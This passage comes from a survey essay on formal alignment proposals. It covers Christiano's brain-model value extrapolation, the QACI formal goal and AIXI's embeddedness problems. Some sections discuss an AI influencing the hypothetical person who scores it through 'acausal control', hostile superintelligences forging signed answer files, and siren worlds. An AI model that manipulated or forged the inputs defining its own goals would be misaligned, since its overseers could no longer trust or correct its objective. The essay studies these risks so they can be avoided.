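Kosoy and Appel also consider the obvious reply that even a thousand bits isn't many. For a thousand-bit explanation, the error bound allows the predictor about a thousand mistakes, and a machine that receives a video feed could make that many very quickly. They answer that practical learning methods can do much worse than the bound. In their example, an agent gets a reward only if it enters the right n-digit password. A ten-digit password contains only 33 bits, but there are ten billion possible passwords to try. They add that once only a few good hypotheses remain, the data that would distinguish them may arrive slowly.

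This answer matters more for reference than for prediction, since a definition that reads a fixed file gets no later data to correct it. The relative costs matter too. If locators are longer than laws, then a universe whose laws take 50 extra bits but whose locator is 200 bits shorter has odds of 2¹⁵⁰ to 1 over the true one, as long as both produce the file. (Simulators who wanted to capture the definition could aim for exactly this.)

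Kosoy and Appel also point out that an agent of this kind initially finds it about equally plausible that it is a robot or a random clump of dust in outer space, because the two bridge rules are about equally hard to write down. The prior doesn't favour people, or even organised matter, as the source of data, so if a definition picks out Alice, it is because of what is in the file.

### From a record to a person who can answer questions

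*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) appeared four months before Christiano published a formal specification of his own. His 2012 proposal requires a model of Alice that can be put somewhere else and left to think, rather than her position in the universe.

He wrote most of the essay while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford. His summary in *Formalizing Value Extrapolation* gives a practical motive. Ideally, a lot of philosophy would come before defining good values, but the threat of catastrophe leaves no time for it. It may be better to concentrate on avoiding death and delegate the philosophy to a hypothetical person with more time. The definition has two parts, labelled H and T in the discussion.

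H is the model of the brain, which the brute-force search has to find from the neuroimaging data. Many models will explain the data, but the search can use a simplicity prior to choose among them. The result is either the shortest program that reproduces the data or a weighted mixture of all the programs that do. A table of the recorded readings fits the data perfectly, but it is as long as the record and can't be used to answer new questions. If the record is long and the brain's behaviour has regularities, a program that captures them is shorter than the table and can also be used to answer new questions.

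T is the environment, an idealised computer with no limit on time or memory. It is easy to define. Christiano says that either the mathematical definition of a Turing machine with an input tape or a formal specification of a version of Python with unlimited memory would do. The model of Alice can use this computer to run any program it can write.

If Alice accidentally starts a program that never finishes, the process hangs and the definition never produces an answer. A commenter says that when this happens on a real computer, he just kills the program and starts again. Christiano replies that a safeguard can stop any program that takes more than, say, a million years. But Alice will eventually need to run computations with no fixed limit, and then a time limit won't work. Someone else suggests giving T an instruction that reveals whether a program will ever halt, which no real computer can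 have but a hypothetical one like T could.

### How the answer becomes a goal

In the version that *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes, Alice outputs a utility function, which the AI adopts. In the discussion, the process instead "just outputs a number", and the AI tries to make that number as large as possible.

The number that H and T produce may depend on what the AI does, even though H and T are mathematical objects and their output is as fixed as the millionth digit of π, because Alice may base the number on the AI's behavior. With an unlimited computer, she can simulate worlds like Earth, find the AI in them, and watch it. If she outputs 1 when the AI hands control to a better-designed successor and 0 when it doesn't, an AI that works this out has a reason to hand over control. Christiano hopes that the hypothetical person could steer the AI in detail this way, and notes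 that she could even watch the AI reasoning about her while she decides how to score it.

One commenter describes the arrangement as a trade. The AI cares only about a computation, and the people inside that computation care a great deal about our world but have no power in it. The AI uses its own power to make our world good, and in return they give it a high number.

On this reading, the AI's goal refers to a computation rather than to our world, which comes in only because Alice thinks about it. She has to find our world among all the worlds her computer can simulate, which is the problem we started with. She could use the same method, with her own memories as the data, and look for the simplest program that simulates a world containing a person with those memories. This is progress, because a human who can spend centuries on the search is better able to notice a mistake than a formula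 is. But the definition now relies on laws and locators twice, and Alice carries out the second use, so the first must already have specified her correctly.

A participant in the discussion doubts that this can work. He expects that nobody can make a self-contained map of the world, and thinks that the process of making observations has to be part of the solution. He also asks why a single number should be enough to compare everything the AI might do. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* starts from the more familiar kind of utility function, which gives each possible world w the value

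U(w) = how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI should then take the action with the highest expected value of U. But that requires a theory of what would happen if the AI took an action, and philosophers disagree about what that theory should be. According to the page, we can delegate this question too, for example by letting the hypothetical person, Alice, score each action between 0 and 1. The AI's builders then don't have to say what a world is or how actions lead to worlds, because Alice handles both.

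### The shortest description may be the whole universe

A human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. Even at one bit each, a program that lists Alice's connections takes 10¹⁴ bits, or about 12 terabytes. A program that simulates the universe and locates Alice in it doesn't need the list, because the simulation produces her connections. If the universe has simple laws and a simple beginning, and nothing in it happens by chance, this program might take only thousands of bits. A search for the simplest model of Alice would then return a model of the whole universe.

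If physics involves chance, the gap is narrower, because the universe program would have to list the outcomes of the chance events that show up in the record. But it would still have a large advantage, since it derives the general facts about human brains from physics and evolution, while a standalone program has to include them.

The length of the record also matters, because a program longer than the record does worse than a stored copy of it. A program that lists 10¹⁴ connections therefore can't do best on a file of a million bits. The standalone program that does best on a short file is a sketch of a human brain that matches the scans and guesses the rest, so the definition picks out someone like Alice rather than Alice herself. Present technology can record tens of terabytes, though, so a builder who wants a standalone model can at least collect enough data for one to compete.

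A model of the whole universe isn't obviously a bad result, since Alice as she occurs in the universe's true physics is the most accurate Alice possible. But the definition has to put her in front of a new computer, and a program that simulates the universe and prints her scans has no input for one. The builder can fix this by recording what Alice saw and heard as well as what her brain did, and allowing only programs that take the sights and sounds as input and return the brain activity. A program that simulates the universe then needs a second locator to specify where in the simulation the inputs go.

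But a program could insert the inputs at many places. One program might replace the light that leaves a computer screen in Alice's room, while another might replace the signals in her optic nerves. The two agree on the recorded data, because those inputs really occurred, but they give different results when the inputs are new. In the first program, Alice still has her body and her room, and she will die of old age within decades, long before she finishes centuries of reflection. The recorded data doesn't rule this program out.

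Another fix is to penalise programs for running time. Simulating a universe takes vastly more steps than simulating a brain, so this penalty favours standalone models. But it also favours fast approximations of Alice over slow, faithful ones.

### Past behaviour and a strange environment

Even a standalone model has only been tested on what Alice did in ordinary surroundings, but the definition depends on what she would do alone with an infinitely powerful computer. Two models that make the same predictions for every scan can still predict different behavior in that situation.

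The defence is that unnecessary exceptions take extra bits to encode, which makes a model less probable. A model that behaves like Alice on Earth but recommends torture after a hundred years alone has to contain an extra rule. If that rule takes 60 bits, the odds are about 10¹⁸ to 1 in favour of the same model without it. The same reasoning makes most of the disagreements one could invent improbable, and it's why we expect the sun to rise tomorrow.

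The preference for short programs doesn't rule out exceptions that need little or no extra code. A program that reads the scanner's memory will return whatever the memory holds next, which after the session might be another patient's scan. Because the data did come from that memory, the program would need an extra rule to stop at Alice. The error bound doesn't help either, because the hypothetical environment is a different source of data. Scans of Alice in many unusual situations would eliminate more of the wrong models, but nobody can record what she does after five hundred years.

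*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that any simplification in the brain model becomes a decision about ethics. It gives the example of a person who is less charitable when hungry, which suggests a model without hunger. But the ability to suffer from hunger may be part of what makes people care about others, which suggests a model that can be hungry but makes no decisions in that state. After centuries of simulated reflection, small choices like this could lead to very different values. The objection is strongest against a model that engineers build by hand. In Christiano's version, a search selects the model, so nobody has to decide about hunger. But the search selects by program length, and there's no reason to think program length is sensitive to what matters in ethics.

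Even a perfect model, one that does exactly what Alice would do, might produce a result we don't like. One commenter asks Christiano to imagine being kidnapped and locked in a box for life to answer one obvious moral question, whether to cure Brad of cancer. He might go mad after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replies that a person with unlimited computing power wouldn't be in a bare box. She would probably begin by creating a pleasant place to work and a community to work with, which could be copies of herself or other people she reconstructs by simulating worlds like Earth.

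The commenters aren't satisfied. One says the task is far too hard for one person, who would have to create these people, organise them into a productive society, and keep everyone's values, including her own, from drifting. Another thinks she might create an attractive companion, then further pleasures, and put off the problem forever. A third objection is that no decent person would simulate worlds like Earth by brute force, because some of them would be full of suffering. This objection is especially serious because she would also find our world by simulating such worlds.

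Christiano also worries that a person who finds herself with an infinitely powerful computer will soon realise that she is hypothetical, since no such computer exists. He thinks that if this happened to him, his views about the moral importance of hypothetical people would change. Another participant adds that if Alice's values are partly selfish, the simulated Alice may tell the AI to look after the simulated people at the expense of the biological ones, because her "me" refers to the Alice in the computation. Even a perfect copy of Alice's mind could therefore refer to different people with the same words.

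*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* allows that different starting points might lead to the same answer, because the best values might stand out so clearly that almost anyone would find them eventually. It doesn't treat this as certain enough to bet the future on. One commenter would like to test the process empirically under good conditions. That would be worth doing, but an experiment with real people could cover only the beginning of a process that is supposed to last for centuries.

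*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes a danger that would remain even if Alice stayed sane and kept her values. A siren world is a terrible world that passes every test we would think to apply to it. The post first imagines a hostile superintelligence that designs such a world, then points out that no designer is needed. Siren worlds are already among the possible worlds, so a search through all of them will find some, and anyone who inspects one will be fooled. The post cites the search in Christiano's proposal as an example and as the inspiration for the idea. Alice could protect herself by searching less widely, for instance by considering only worlds she could reach from the present by steps she understands, but she would have to think of this before she started searching.

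### Can the AI influence the answer?

If the AI's goal is to raise a number that Alice chooses, it has a motive to get her to choose a large one. It can't send her a message, but she may try to predict what it would do under various definitions, and then its policy affects her conclusions. For example, the AI might be disposed to cooperate only if she sets it an easy task. A participant in the discussion calls this acausal control because the influence runs through her prediction, without physical contact. On reflection, he considers it a strong argument against the whole approach, and one that applies whatever the hypothetical person outputs.

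Another participant answers that the AI can't control a program that takes no input from it. He calls this a reverse AI box because it is meant to keep the AI out, whereas the boxes safety researchers have long discussed are meant to keep an AI in. The hypothetical process should take no input at all and output its result blindly. It should also avoid running the AI internally, but he doesn't count this as an additional problem because the process already has to avoid running any other dangerous AI.

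Under complete blindness, the goal's value wouldn't depend on the AI's behaviour, so the AI would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. Someone in the process has to look at the AI at some point. The participant who proposed the reverse box distinguishes between two things the AI might control. It should control the value of the goal, since that's what it means to pursue a goal, but not the researchers who write the goal's definition. So Alice and her colleagues would write the definition without thinking about this particular AI, and the definition itself would include a rule for scoring what the AI does.

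This seems to be the right answer, though it relies on Alice's discipline, since the definitions of H and T don't enforce the order of the two steps. Another participant thinks that Christiano sees the separation as a rule of thumb, which the simulated people might relax once they know enough theory to reason about the AI safely. They would need to know a lot, because the AI might be smarter than they are.

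### What the proposal takes for granted

Kosoy's more basic objection is that all of this presupposes a formal specification of a human. She thinks either people could construct one by hand, which would take a great deal of neuroscience, or the AI could infer one from observations, which would take care because simulated worlds might interfere. Her own approach needs the same specification, so she doesn't claim an advantage on this point.

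Christiano's brute-force search belongs to the second kind. Its great advantage is that it needs only a file of recorded data and a rule for choosing a model, rather than a solution to an unsolved problem in neuroscience. But the rule favours the shortest explanation of the file, and brain scans depend on the scanner, the hospital and the rest of the universe as well as on Alice, so the chosen model may not be a model of her. A builder can rule out some wrong models by making the file longer, including Alice's inputs, or restricting the form of the models, but none of these steps comes with a proof that the remaining model is Alice.

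## How can one computer file be located in a formal model of the universe?

Christiano's definition has to recover a person from records of her brain. A later proposal, QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"), only has to find a computer file. Alice reads the file and answers whatever message it contains, and the AI's goal refers to the answer she would have written if the file had contained a particular question. QACI doesn't need a separate model of her brain because a formal model of the universe already includes her.

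Leake and Persson, of the alignment research organisation Orthogonal, set out the mathematics in 2023 in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. It is the most fully worked attempt to tie a formal goal to one string of bits on a real computer. They call this string a "blob". Leake describes herself as Orthogonal's co-founder and head of research.

### What would Alice have answered?

Leake's *an evangelion dialogue explaining the qaci alignment plan* describes the procedure. Alice's computer fills a file with several gigabytes of random data, and she reads it straight away. If it looks random, as it almost certainly will, she has nothing to answer. If it contains a message, she spends about a week on a reply and saves it in a second file. To define the AI's goal, we take a formal model of the world, replace the random data with a request such as "return a good scoring of actions", run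 the model, and read her reply. The reply is a mathematical expression that scores each action available to the AI between 0 and 1, and the AI looks for an action with a high score.

The random file therefore works as an address. A string that long is very unlikely to turn up anywhere else in our world by chance, though it contains no information about what Alice wants. Her week ends before anyone launches the AI, so the AI can't flatter or threaten her while she writes.

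*Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change* argues that a file is an easier target than diamonds because QACI needs only data with a causal link to a human. But this human then gets all the power. A participant in the discussion of *all we need is a pointer* is 60% confident that almost everyone would arrive at nearly the same values if they were rational enough. If that's wrong, he says, the only sure protection is to be the person in Alice's position.

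An earlier version, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, used a "carver", a function that returned all the ways of splitting a world into a piece of data and a remainder. The carver could locate the question and answer at any time in history, including a future in which a hostile AI had planted them. *QACI the problem of blob location* rules this out by requiring the question to come before the answer, and the answer before the AI. The 2023 formalisation also requires a fixed order, but enforces it with additional files.

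### Weighing the states of possible universes

Leake and Persson begin with a set of world-states, each of which describes an entire universe at one moment. They propose generating these world-states with a universal quantum Turing machine, which resembles the reference machine of Solomonoff induction but can be in many configurations at once, each with its own weight. Each configuration is a world-state, and the configurations at a given step correspond to the branches of a quantum universe. Since the machine is universal, at least one starting tape makes it run the laws of our physics. An ordinary Turing machine could run them too, but it might need exponentially more steps.

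The number of steps matters because later states get less weight, with step n weighted in proportion to 1/(n+1)². A state 10⁶⁰ steps after the start therefore gets a weight of about 10⁻¹²⁰, roughly the probability of 400 heads in a row. If the weight halved at every step instead, the state would be as improbable as 10⁶⁰ heads in a row, and a world as old as ours would hardly count. Similarly, a starting tape that spells out the binary number N gets a weight proportional to 1/(N+1)², so each extra bit divides the weight by about four.

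The definition also has to specify which states lie in the future of which, and the proposed formula does this incorrectly. To measure the extent to which state B lies in the future of state A, it multiplies the weight of A at some step by the weight of B at a later step, and computes both weights from the beginning of the universe. It doesn't check that A led to B. If Alice flies to Paris in one branch and to Rome in another, the formula counts her dinner in Rome as part of the future of her arrival in Paris. Similarly, the state in which her file holds a new question would have the same future as the state in which it holds random data, provided both occur at the same step, which would defeat the purpose of replacing the file.

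Starting the machine from A itself and measuring how much weight reaches B seems like a straightforward repair. Leake isn't very confident in this part of the construction either, and asks for help from someone who knows more physics.

### Taking a file out of a world and putting another one in

The locators in Christiano's setting only have to read data. A QACI locator has to replace it as well, so it consists of two programs. The program f takes a world-state ω and splits it into the blob b and a remainder τ, which holds everything else in the world. The program g takes a remainder and any string of the same length as b, and builds a complete world-state. The two programs have to satisfy

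f(ω) = (b, τ), and f(g(b′, τ)) = (b′, τ) for every string b′ of that length.

In words, f must find the blob in the original world, and if g replaces the blob with any other string, f must find that string and the same remainder.

The second condition ensures that f reads the string from the world. If f simply stored a copy of b and always returned it, it would pass the first condition but fail the second, because it would still return b after g had inserted a different string.

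A slightly more elaborate program passes both. Suppose b is 1011 and some unrelated memory cells hold 0000. The program f can read those cells and flip the first, third and fourth bits, which gives 1011. Before g writes a string to the cells, it flips the same three bits. f then recovers every string that g inserts, although the cells have nothing to do with Alice's file. The pattern of flips is a mask, and it has to be as long as the blob. The two-way condition therefore doesn't exclude programs that store the blob as a mask, and they are disfavored only because a long mask makes the program long.

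The two-way condition also leaves open how a program treats contents that the file never had. A program could read Alice's real file correctly but flip the bits in the first half of any file whose second half is all zeros. Alice's file holds random data, which doesn't end in gigabytes of zeros, so the rule has no effect on it. But the rule would turn a short question padded with zeros into gibberish. The program still meets the condition, because flipping the same bits twice restores them. Only its extra length counts against it, so the definition again has to rely on simplicity to choose the plain reading.

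### How the definition weighs a location

For a given pair of programs, Leake and Persson keep only the world-states with the greatest weight among those where f finds the blob, which usually means the earliest. They then give each location the weight

K(f, g) × W(ω) × the average over all b′ of S(ω, g(b′, τ)) / (running time of g + running time of f).

K measures the simplicity of the two programs, f and g. The suggested formula for K gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of about 4^(−ℓ), compared with 2^(−ℓ) in the universal prior. The sum needs this steeper penalty to stay finite because it includes programs that begin with other programs. f and g are weighed together, so information that both use is counted only once. W is the weight of the world-state in the stretch of time being searched.

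The penalty for running time is mild in comparison. Running for four times as many steps reduces the weight as much as adding one bit to the program, and running for a thousand times as many reduces it as much as adding about five bits. The remainder τ can't be penalized for its size, since it contains the rest of the universe. But if f has to write τ out, it needs at least one step per bit, so larger worlds still lose some weight.

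S measures how much history two world-states share. If a quantum process generated Alice's file, the same process produced other strings in other branches, and those branches share our branch's history up to the moment the file was generated. A good replacement makes our branch very similar to one of them.

The score matters because computers copy files. Suppose Alice's computer has already made a backup. A program that changes only the backup produces a world in which the two copies disagree, and hardly any branch contains such a world. The backup therefore gets almost no weight as a location, while the original file, at the moment before the backup, gets a lot. In practice, a random-number generator also leaves traces in other parts of the machine, so the program g has to change those traces consistently or act before they form.

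### A universe with 36 cells

Suppose a universe is a row of 36 cells, each holding 0 or 1. Alice flips a coin four times and writes the results, 1011, in cells 9 to 12. The laws of this universe fix the other cells, putting 0000 in cells 1 to 4 and, by coincidence, 1011 in cells 25 to 28. Such coincidences are common with short strings. A four-bit string could start in 32 other places, and each matches with a probability of about 1/16, so we should expect about two duplicates.

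The coin flips create 16 branches of equal weight. To keep the arithmetic simple, we consider only the moment after the flips, assume that all programs take equally long, and set the shared-past score to 1 if the altered row occurs in some branch and to 0 otherwise.

| How the program finds 1011 | Factor for extra length | Weight of branches where it works | Average shared past | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
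| Reads Alice's cells, 9 to 12 | 1 | 1/16 | 1 | 1/16 |
| Reads the duplicate, 25 to 28 | 1 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Reads cells 1 to 4 with a stored mask | 1/256 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/4,096 |

Alice's cells contain 1011 in only one of 16 branches, but all 16 possible replacements occur somewhere. The duplicate is present in every branch, but of the 16 strings that g could write there, only 1011 gives a row that occurs. The two effects cancel, so the true location and the duplicate tie. The masked program has the same disadvantage as the duplicate and must also store four bits, each of which divides its weight by four.

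A longer file solves the problem of duplicates. Specifying one atom and one nanosecond in the observable universe takes about 355 bits, so a random 1,000-bit file has a chance of about 2⁻⁶⁴⁵ of being matched by accident at another atom and nanosecond. With a file of several gigabytes, both accidental duplicates and stored masks become negligible.

But a longer file doesn't help distinguish it from other random data. Suppose Bob flips four coins and writes the results in cells 17 to 20. In our branch he gets 0110, so there is no duplicate. In one sixteenth of all branches, however, he gets 1011, and every replacement for his string also occurs in some branch. A program that reads Bob's cells therefore scores 1/16 × 1 = 1/16, the same as one that reads Alice's. If they both flip a billion coins, each location scores 2 to the minus one billion. The scores are equal because the definition sums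 over branches, and nothing so far restricts it to ours.

This is another form of the difficulty with using coin flips as data. A random string does little to select a world. Its length makes accidental copies within one branch unlikely, but other information has to establish which branch and which random data the builders mean.

### Two observations around the question

The full definition includes two more files, μ₁ and μ₂, which Leake and Persson call observations and which could supply this information. Someone produces μ₁ before the question file exists, and μ₂ after it but before the AI's launch. They might contain a dump of Wikipedia, a copy of a language model, an explanation of the QACI plan, and the AI's own code. The files are highly structured, so, like brain scans, they favour programs that simulate our world over programs that store a copy of the files.

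The search first locates μ₁ among all the universes, then looks for both the question and μ₂ in the future of μ₁. It keeps a combination only if μ₂ lies further in the question's future than the question lies in μ₂'s future.

This breaks the tie with Bob if μ₂ includes a copy of Alice's string. In every branch where the search finds μ₂, her cells then held 1011 earlier, while Bob's cells held 1011 in only one sixteenth of those branches. Alice's location now wins by 16 to 1 in the small universe, and by 2ⁿ to 1 if the string has n bits. The copy inside μ₂ isn't a serious rival, because changing it alone would make it disagree with the original. An encyclopaedia and a language model wouldn't break the tie, since they fit Bob's branches just as well. The copy is easy to include because the AI's goal already mentions the string. But Alice's advantage also depends on repairing the definition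 of the future, because the published formula would count μ₂ as following the question even if the two belonged to different branches.

The files can also share part of their locators. An extra string, ξ, might specify how to extract a laptop's memory from the laws of physics. The simplicity penalty applies to this string once, and each search then adds only a memory address and a date. This makes the definition more likely to find the question and the answer in the same way. Leake considers letting ξ draw on the observations without penalty, but rejects this because programs could then return the observations as constants without finding them in the world. The mask shows how such programs could still pass the two-way condition.

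### Recognising a genuine answer

Once the definition has a location for the question, it can insert a new question q′ and search the resulting future for a reply. We don't know the reply in advance, so the search has to consider every possible text. Without a further constraint, it would return whatever text is easiest to find, such as a file full of zeros, which exists on almost every computer.

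Leake and Persson therefore require Alice to sign her reply. If her text is π, the search looks for

H(π followed by q′), followed by π,

where H is a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. They set this string at 2³¹ bits, or about 268 megabytes. One reader of their post objected that signing was a very unorthodox choice with no visible purpose. Its purpose is to make a genuine reply hard to mistake for other data, and to tie it to the question that Alice received.

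The proposal depends entirely on this hash, and nobody has specified one. According to Leake and Persson, different inputs should rarely give the same output. The AI must be unable to compute the hash by any trick, but the people who run the scheme must be able to compute it. They suggest a hash that requires a quantum computer, with the AI confined to ordinary ones. The hash must also take longer to compute than a correct f or g could run.

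Without this last requirement, f could forge signatures. It could read some unsigned text, compute the matching hash, and use it as a mask on neighbouring cells so that the text appeared to be signed. Unlike the earlier mask, this one needn't be stored in the program, so only the running time counts against it.

It's hard to see how any hash could satisfy this demand. Alice's computer has to finish the hash within a week, and it is a tiny part of the universe that f has to split. If f writes out the remainder bit by bit, it needs far more steps than her computer can perform in that time, so the hash would add almost nothing to the total. The demand only makes sense if f can leave most of the world untouched. Even then, the penalty grows gradually, and a hash that takes a million times as long as the rest of f penalizes a forger only as much as about ten extra bits of program would. Leake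 lists the hash among the open problems. One alternative she suggests is to require f and g to be agents that are trying to find the blob in the intended way, rather than accepting any program that works.

### From the reply to a score

The definition then interprets Alice's text as mathematics in some formal language and discards any text that doesn't parse. A valid reply is a function that takes the files, the hypothesis about the universe and the location of the question, and returns a score for every action.

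Because the reply has access to the location, it can include further calls to QACI. Leake uses these calls to give Alice more than a week to work. At the end of the first week, she can return an expression that means "whatever I would answer if the file contained these notes", and a fresh Alice then reads the notes and continues. Each Alice works for only a week, in ordinary surroundings, so there is much less worry about her going mad than there is about the lone thinker in Christiano's proposal. Alice can also put the result of an uncomputable calculation in a question, because the definition makes sense without anyone carrying out the calculation.

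If a lorry hits Alice during one of the weeks, that call returns nothing useful. Leake therefore arranges the calls in a large network, so that later Alices can compare several earlier answers and ignore a missing one. All the calls use the same location for the question, because searching for it again each time would let errors accumulate.

Finally, the definition combines the scoring functions from all the locations. The simplest method is a weighted average. Leake and Persson also consider a bargaining rule called Rose, which should give hostile scoring functions less to gain by threatening the others. The AI proposes one action and halts. Leake gives the example of a single Linux command, and expects it to build and launch a better AI.

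### What happens when the search finds the wrong file

Leake distinguishes accidental mislocations from adversarial ones. She hopes the accidental ones don't matter much, because their scores should amount to noise, while the correct locations all favour good actions. However, the first possible failure listed in *A rough sketch* is that so many splits might return garbage that they drown out the correct ones. One remedy it suggests is to ask for a choice between two actions, present them in both orders, and count the choice only if the two answers agree.

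Averaging gives limited protection because the AI chooses among a vast number of actions. Noise that cancels out for a typical action will still be large for a few actions, and a search for the highest score tends to find those few.

A further step in the definition makes this worse. For each location of the question, Leake and Persson rescale the weights of the resulting scoring functions to sum to one, so that a correct location doesn't lose influence when its answer is hard to find. But suppose the definition has located Bob's random data, which nobody reads. No one replies to the new question, so a signed answer can occur only through an extraordinary accident or a forgery. This location would have almost no influence without the rescaling, but the rescaling gives the accident or forgery the location's full weight.

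Forgeries are the greater danger. In a universe with many branches, every possible string appears in some branch, and in some branches a hostile AI generates strings on purpose and prepares answers to go with them. Leake asks whether this would let alien superintelligences forge any file that people could devise, and she doesn't have an answer. The preference for early states was meant to help, but it applies only between states for the same pair of programs. A forged file at a different address has its own pair. If it appears a thousand times later, its weight falls by a factor of about a million, but an address that takes ten fewer bits to describe makes up for that.

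The attack could also come from Alice's own week. Somebody in the altered world might launch a dangerous AI before she finishes, and that AI could write her reply for her. We know that nobody did this in our world, where her week is in the past, but events in the altered worlds go differently. A network of calls offers limited protection because every call starts from the same week, so whatever made the launch likely in one would make it likely in the others. Leake lists this problem as unsolved, and a character in her dialogue admits to not having thought of it.

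Even if the definition refers to the right file, the AI has to guess what the definition implies, since nobody can compute it. *The formal goal is a pointer* responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that a goal only has to point to human values, and that a sufficiently advanced AI will learn what those values are anyway. A commenter on Leake's dialogue objects that, with so many constraints on how it may act, the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before it was any use at all. He would prefer a system that starts to help at a modest level, so that its operators could increase its abilities gradually and stop when they had enough.

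## How can the predictor be placed inside the world it describes?

Many goals refer to the machine pursuing them. An AI might have to obey its operator, leave its own off switch alone, or look after a world that contains it. These goals need a model of the world that includes the machine. Solomonoff induction can't supply one because its hypotheses are computer programs, and no computer program can do what the predictor does.

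### Why no hypothesis contains the predictor

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable because it predicts every computable source with only finitely many mistakes, which no program can do. Given any program that predicts the next bit of any sequence, we can write a second program that runs the first on the data so far and prints the opposite of the bit it predicts. The second program is a computable source, yet the first gets every bit wrong. A universe in which events depended on a working Solomonoff predictor would normally be uncomputable too, so the predictor's own hypotheses would not include it.

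AIXI's design also separates the agent from the world it models. Its hypotheses take its actions as input, so the choice of action always happens outside that world. Researchers call this separation the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes's view that the mind is distinct from the body. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating him. AIXI lacks naturalised induction, which is induction by a reasoner that treats itself as part of the physical world.

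A hypothesis can still describe AIXI's hardware in great detail, perhaps by simulating the room, camera, cables and motors. But the voltage on the output cable has to come from the action the program receives as input. Even if a laser in the simulated room cut the computer in half, the voltage on that cable would still follow AIXI's choices.

Some goals can refer to the machine without its reasoning being part of the modelled world. The locator already specifies where actions enter that world and where observations leave it, so a builder could define "this machine" as the box between those two places. That definition would be enough for a goal of keeping the machine dry, but not for a goal about its reasoning, which isn't in the box. If "its operator" means the person who can stop the machine or change how it decides, no hypothesis contains an operator, because nothing that happens in the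 modelled world can affect how AIXI chooses.

The boundary is less of a problem for a definition based on a file made before any AI existed. As far as we know, a computer could simulate Alice's brain and the hospital's scanner, so the true source of her scans can be among the hypotheses even though the prior is uncomputable. Problems arise when the definition has to mention the AI, or when the AI uses the prior to form its own beliefs.

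### The anvil argument

Critics of AIXI illustrate the boundary with a thought experiment in which AIXI has a robot body and is rewarded for scientific discovery. It drops an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, because its hypotheses predict that observations will continue forever.

Even if we allow hypotheses that halt, a program that halts when the anvil lands needs an extra instruction to do so, and nothing in the data so far favours including one. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the program starts out about a million times less probable than the same program without it. AIXI can't learn from the experience either, because the anvil destroys it.

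An AIXI specialist replied that this proves much less than it seems to. For AIXI, receiving no more observations is the same as seeing a black screen forever with the lowest possible reward, which many of its hypotheses predict. Like a child, AIXI may not know that anvils are dangerous before it drops one, but its designers can teach it as parents do, by giving it low rewards when it takes small risks. Hardware damage poses no special difficulty either, because if an accident at step 718 makes one action have the effect of another, the result is a different computable environment, which AIXI's hypotheses include.

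Another objection is that naturalised induction, if anyone ever works it out, will be a computer program, and AIXI's hypotheses already include every computer program. They therefore include a reasoner that models itself correctly. The critics accept this but point out that this reasoner is correct about itself, not about AIXI. In their view, AIXI can consider every way the physical world might be, but not every way AIXI might be located in it.

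One commenter answered that AIXI can consider hypotheses in which its decisions depend on a breakable object. These hypotheses accept one more action from AIXI, ignore all its later actions, and hand control to a subroutine called AGENT inside the simulated world. If AIXI's last effective action drops an anvil on AGENT, the predicted rewards stop. AGENT can only be a computable approximation to AIXI. The commenter was less sure how AIXI would come to give such hypotheses much weight in a world without second chances.

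The participants also disagreed about which hypotheses would be shorter. A program that predicts something unphysical after the anvil lands should be longer, because it has to treat one lump of matter differently from the rest. But every hypothesis that AIXI gives substantial weight already singles out that lump, because AIXI's inputs and outputs are attached there.

The specialist's reply seems right about behaviour, since AIXI could probably learn to avoid anvils with enough safe experience. But the reply doesn't help with reference. A hypothesis in which "one action has the effect of another" can predict the observations correctly without containing the computation that chose the action, so a goal of protecting that computation would have nothing in the hypothesis to refer to.

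Making the agent computable doesn't remove the boundary. AIXItl is a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to length l, each running for at most t steps per decision. It is longer than l, so it isn't among its own hypotheses. One of the critics says that AIXItl might notice a correlation between the contents of its memory chips and its own calculations, but wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting the chips. AIXItl assumes it will keep choosing as AIXItl does, whatever happens to them.

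### Treating actions as data

AIXI's hypotheses take its actions as input, so they are not scored on how well they predict those actions. The most direct fix is to make them predict its actions as well as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI, and say that people have usually assumed, without proof, that it fails.

Suppose two hypotheses fit the observations equally well and have equal weight, but the machine's operator is Alice in one and Bob in the other. The Alice hypothesis gives a probability of 0.9 that the machine fetches coffee next, and the Bob hypothesis gives 0.1. If the machine fetches coffee, AIXI's odds stay even, but joint AIXI's odds move to 9 to 1 in favour of Alice.

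This means the machine's actions can be evidence about who its operator is. That is sensible if the machine really was built to behave differently for different people. But an agent that plans with these probabilities may choose an action because of what the action would be evidence for. If Alice is easier to please than Bob, fetching coffee looks good simply because it raises the probability that Alice is the operator. Decision theorists call this reasoning evidential, and Wyeth and Hutter note that joint AIXI reasons this way.

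They also prove that joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment, in which each observation copies the action before it. For a certain uncomputable sequence of actions, joint AIXI's prior assigns the correct observations a probability that falls to zero as the sequence gets longer. Under AIXI's prior, this probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because the copying rule is one of the hypotheses. The proof relies on an earlier theorem that the universal prior can fail to predict the even-numbered bits of a sequence when each one repeats the bit before it.

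This failure depends on the fact that the universal prior's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than one, which usually seems harmless. If we rescale them to add up to one, joint AIXI does learn every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments involving chance, but the question is open.

The negative result is also limited because it assumes that an adversary chooses the actions. The real joint AIXI chooses its own actions and may never produce the bad sequence, so nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments. The result uses an adversary because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any of its hypotheses. Those hypotheses can contain machines that approximate joint AIXI, but not joint AIXI itself.

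Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring make a more radical proposal, in which the agent is only some bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. "This machine" then has an exact referent. But Wyeth and Hutter aren't convinced that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little about what an agent is.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

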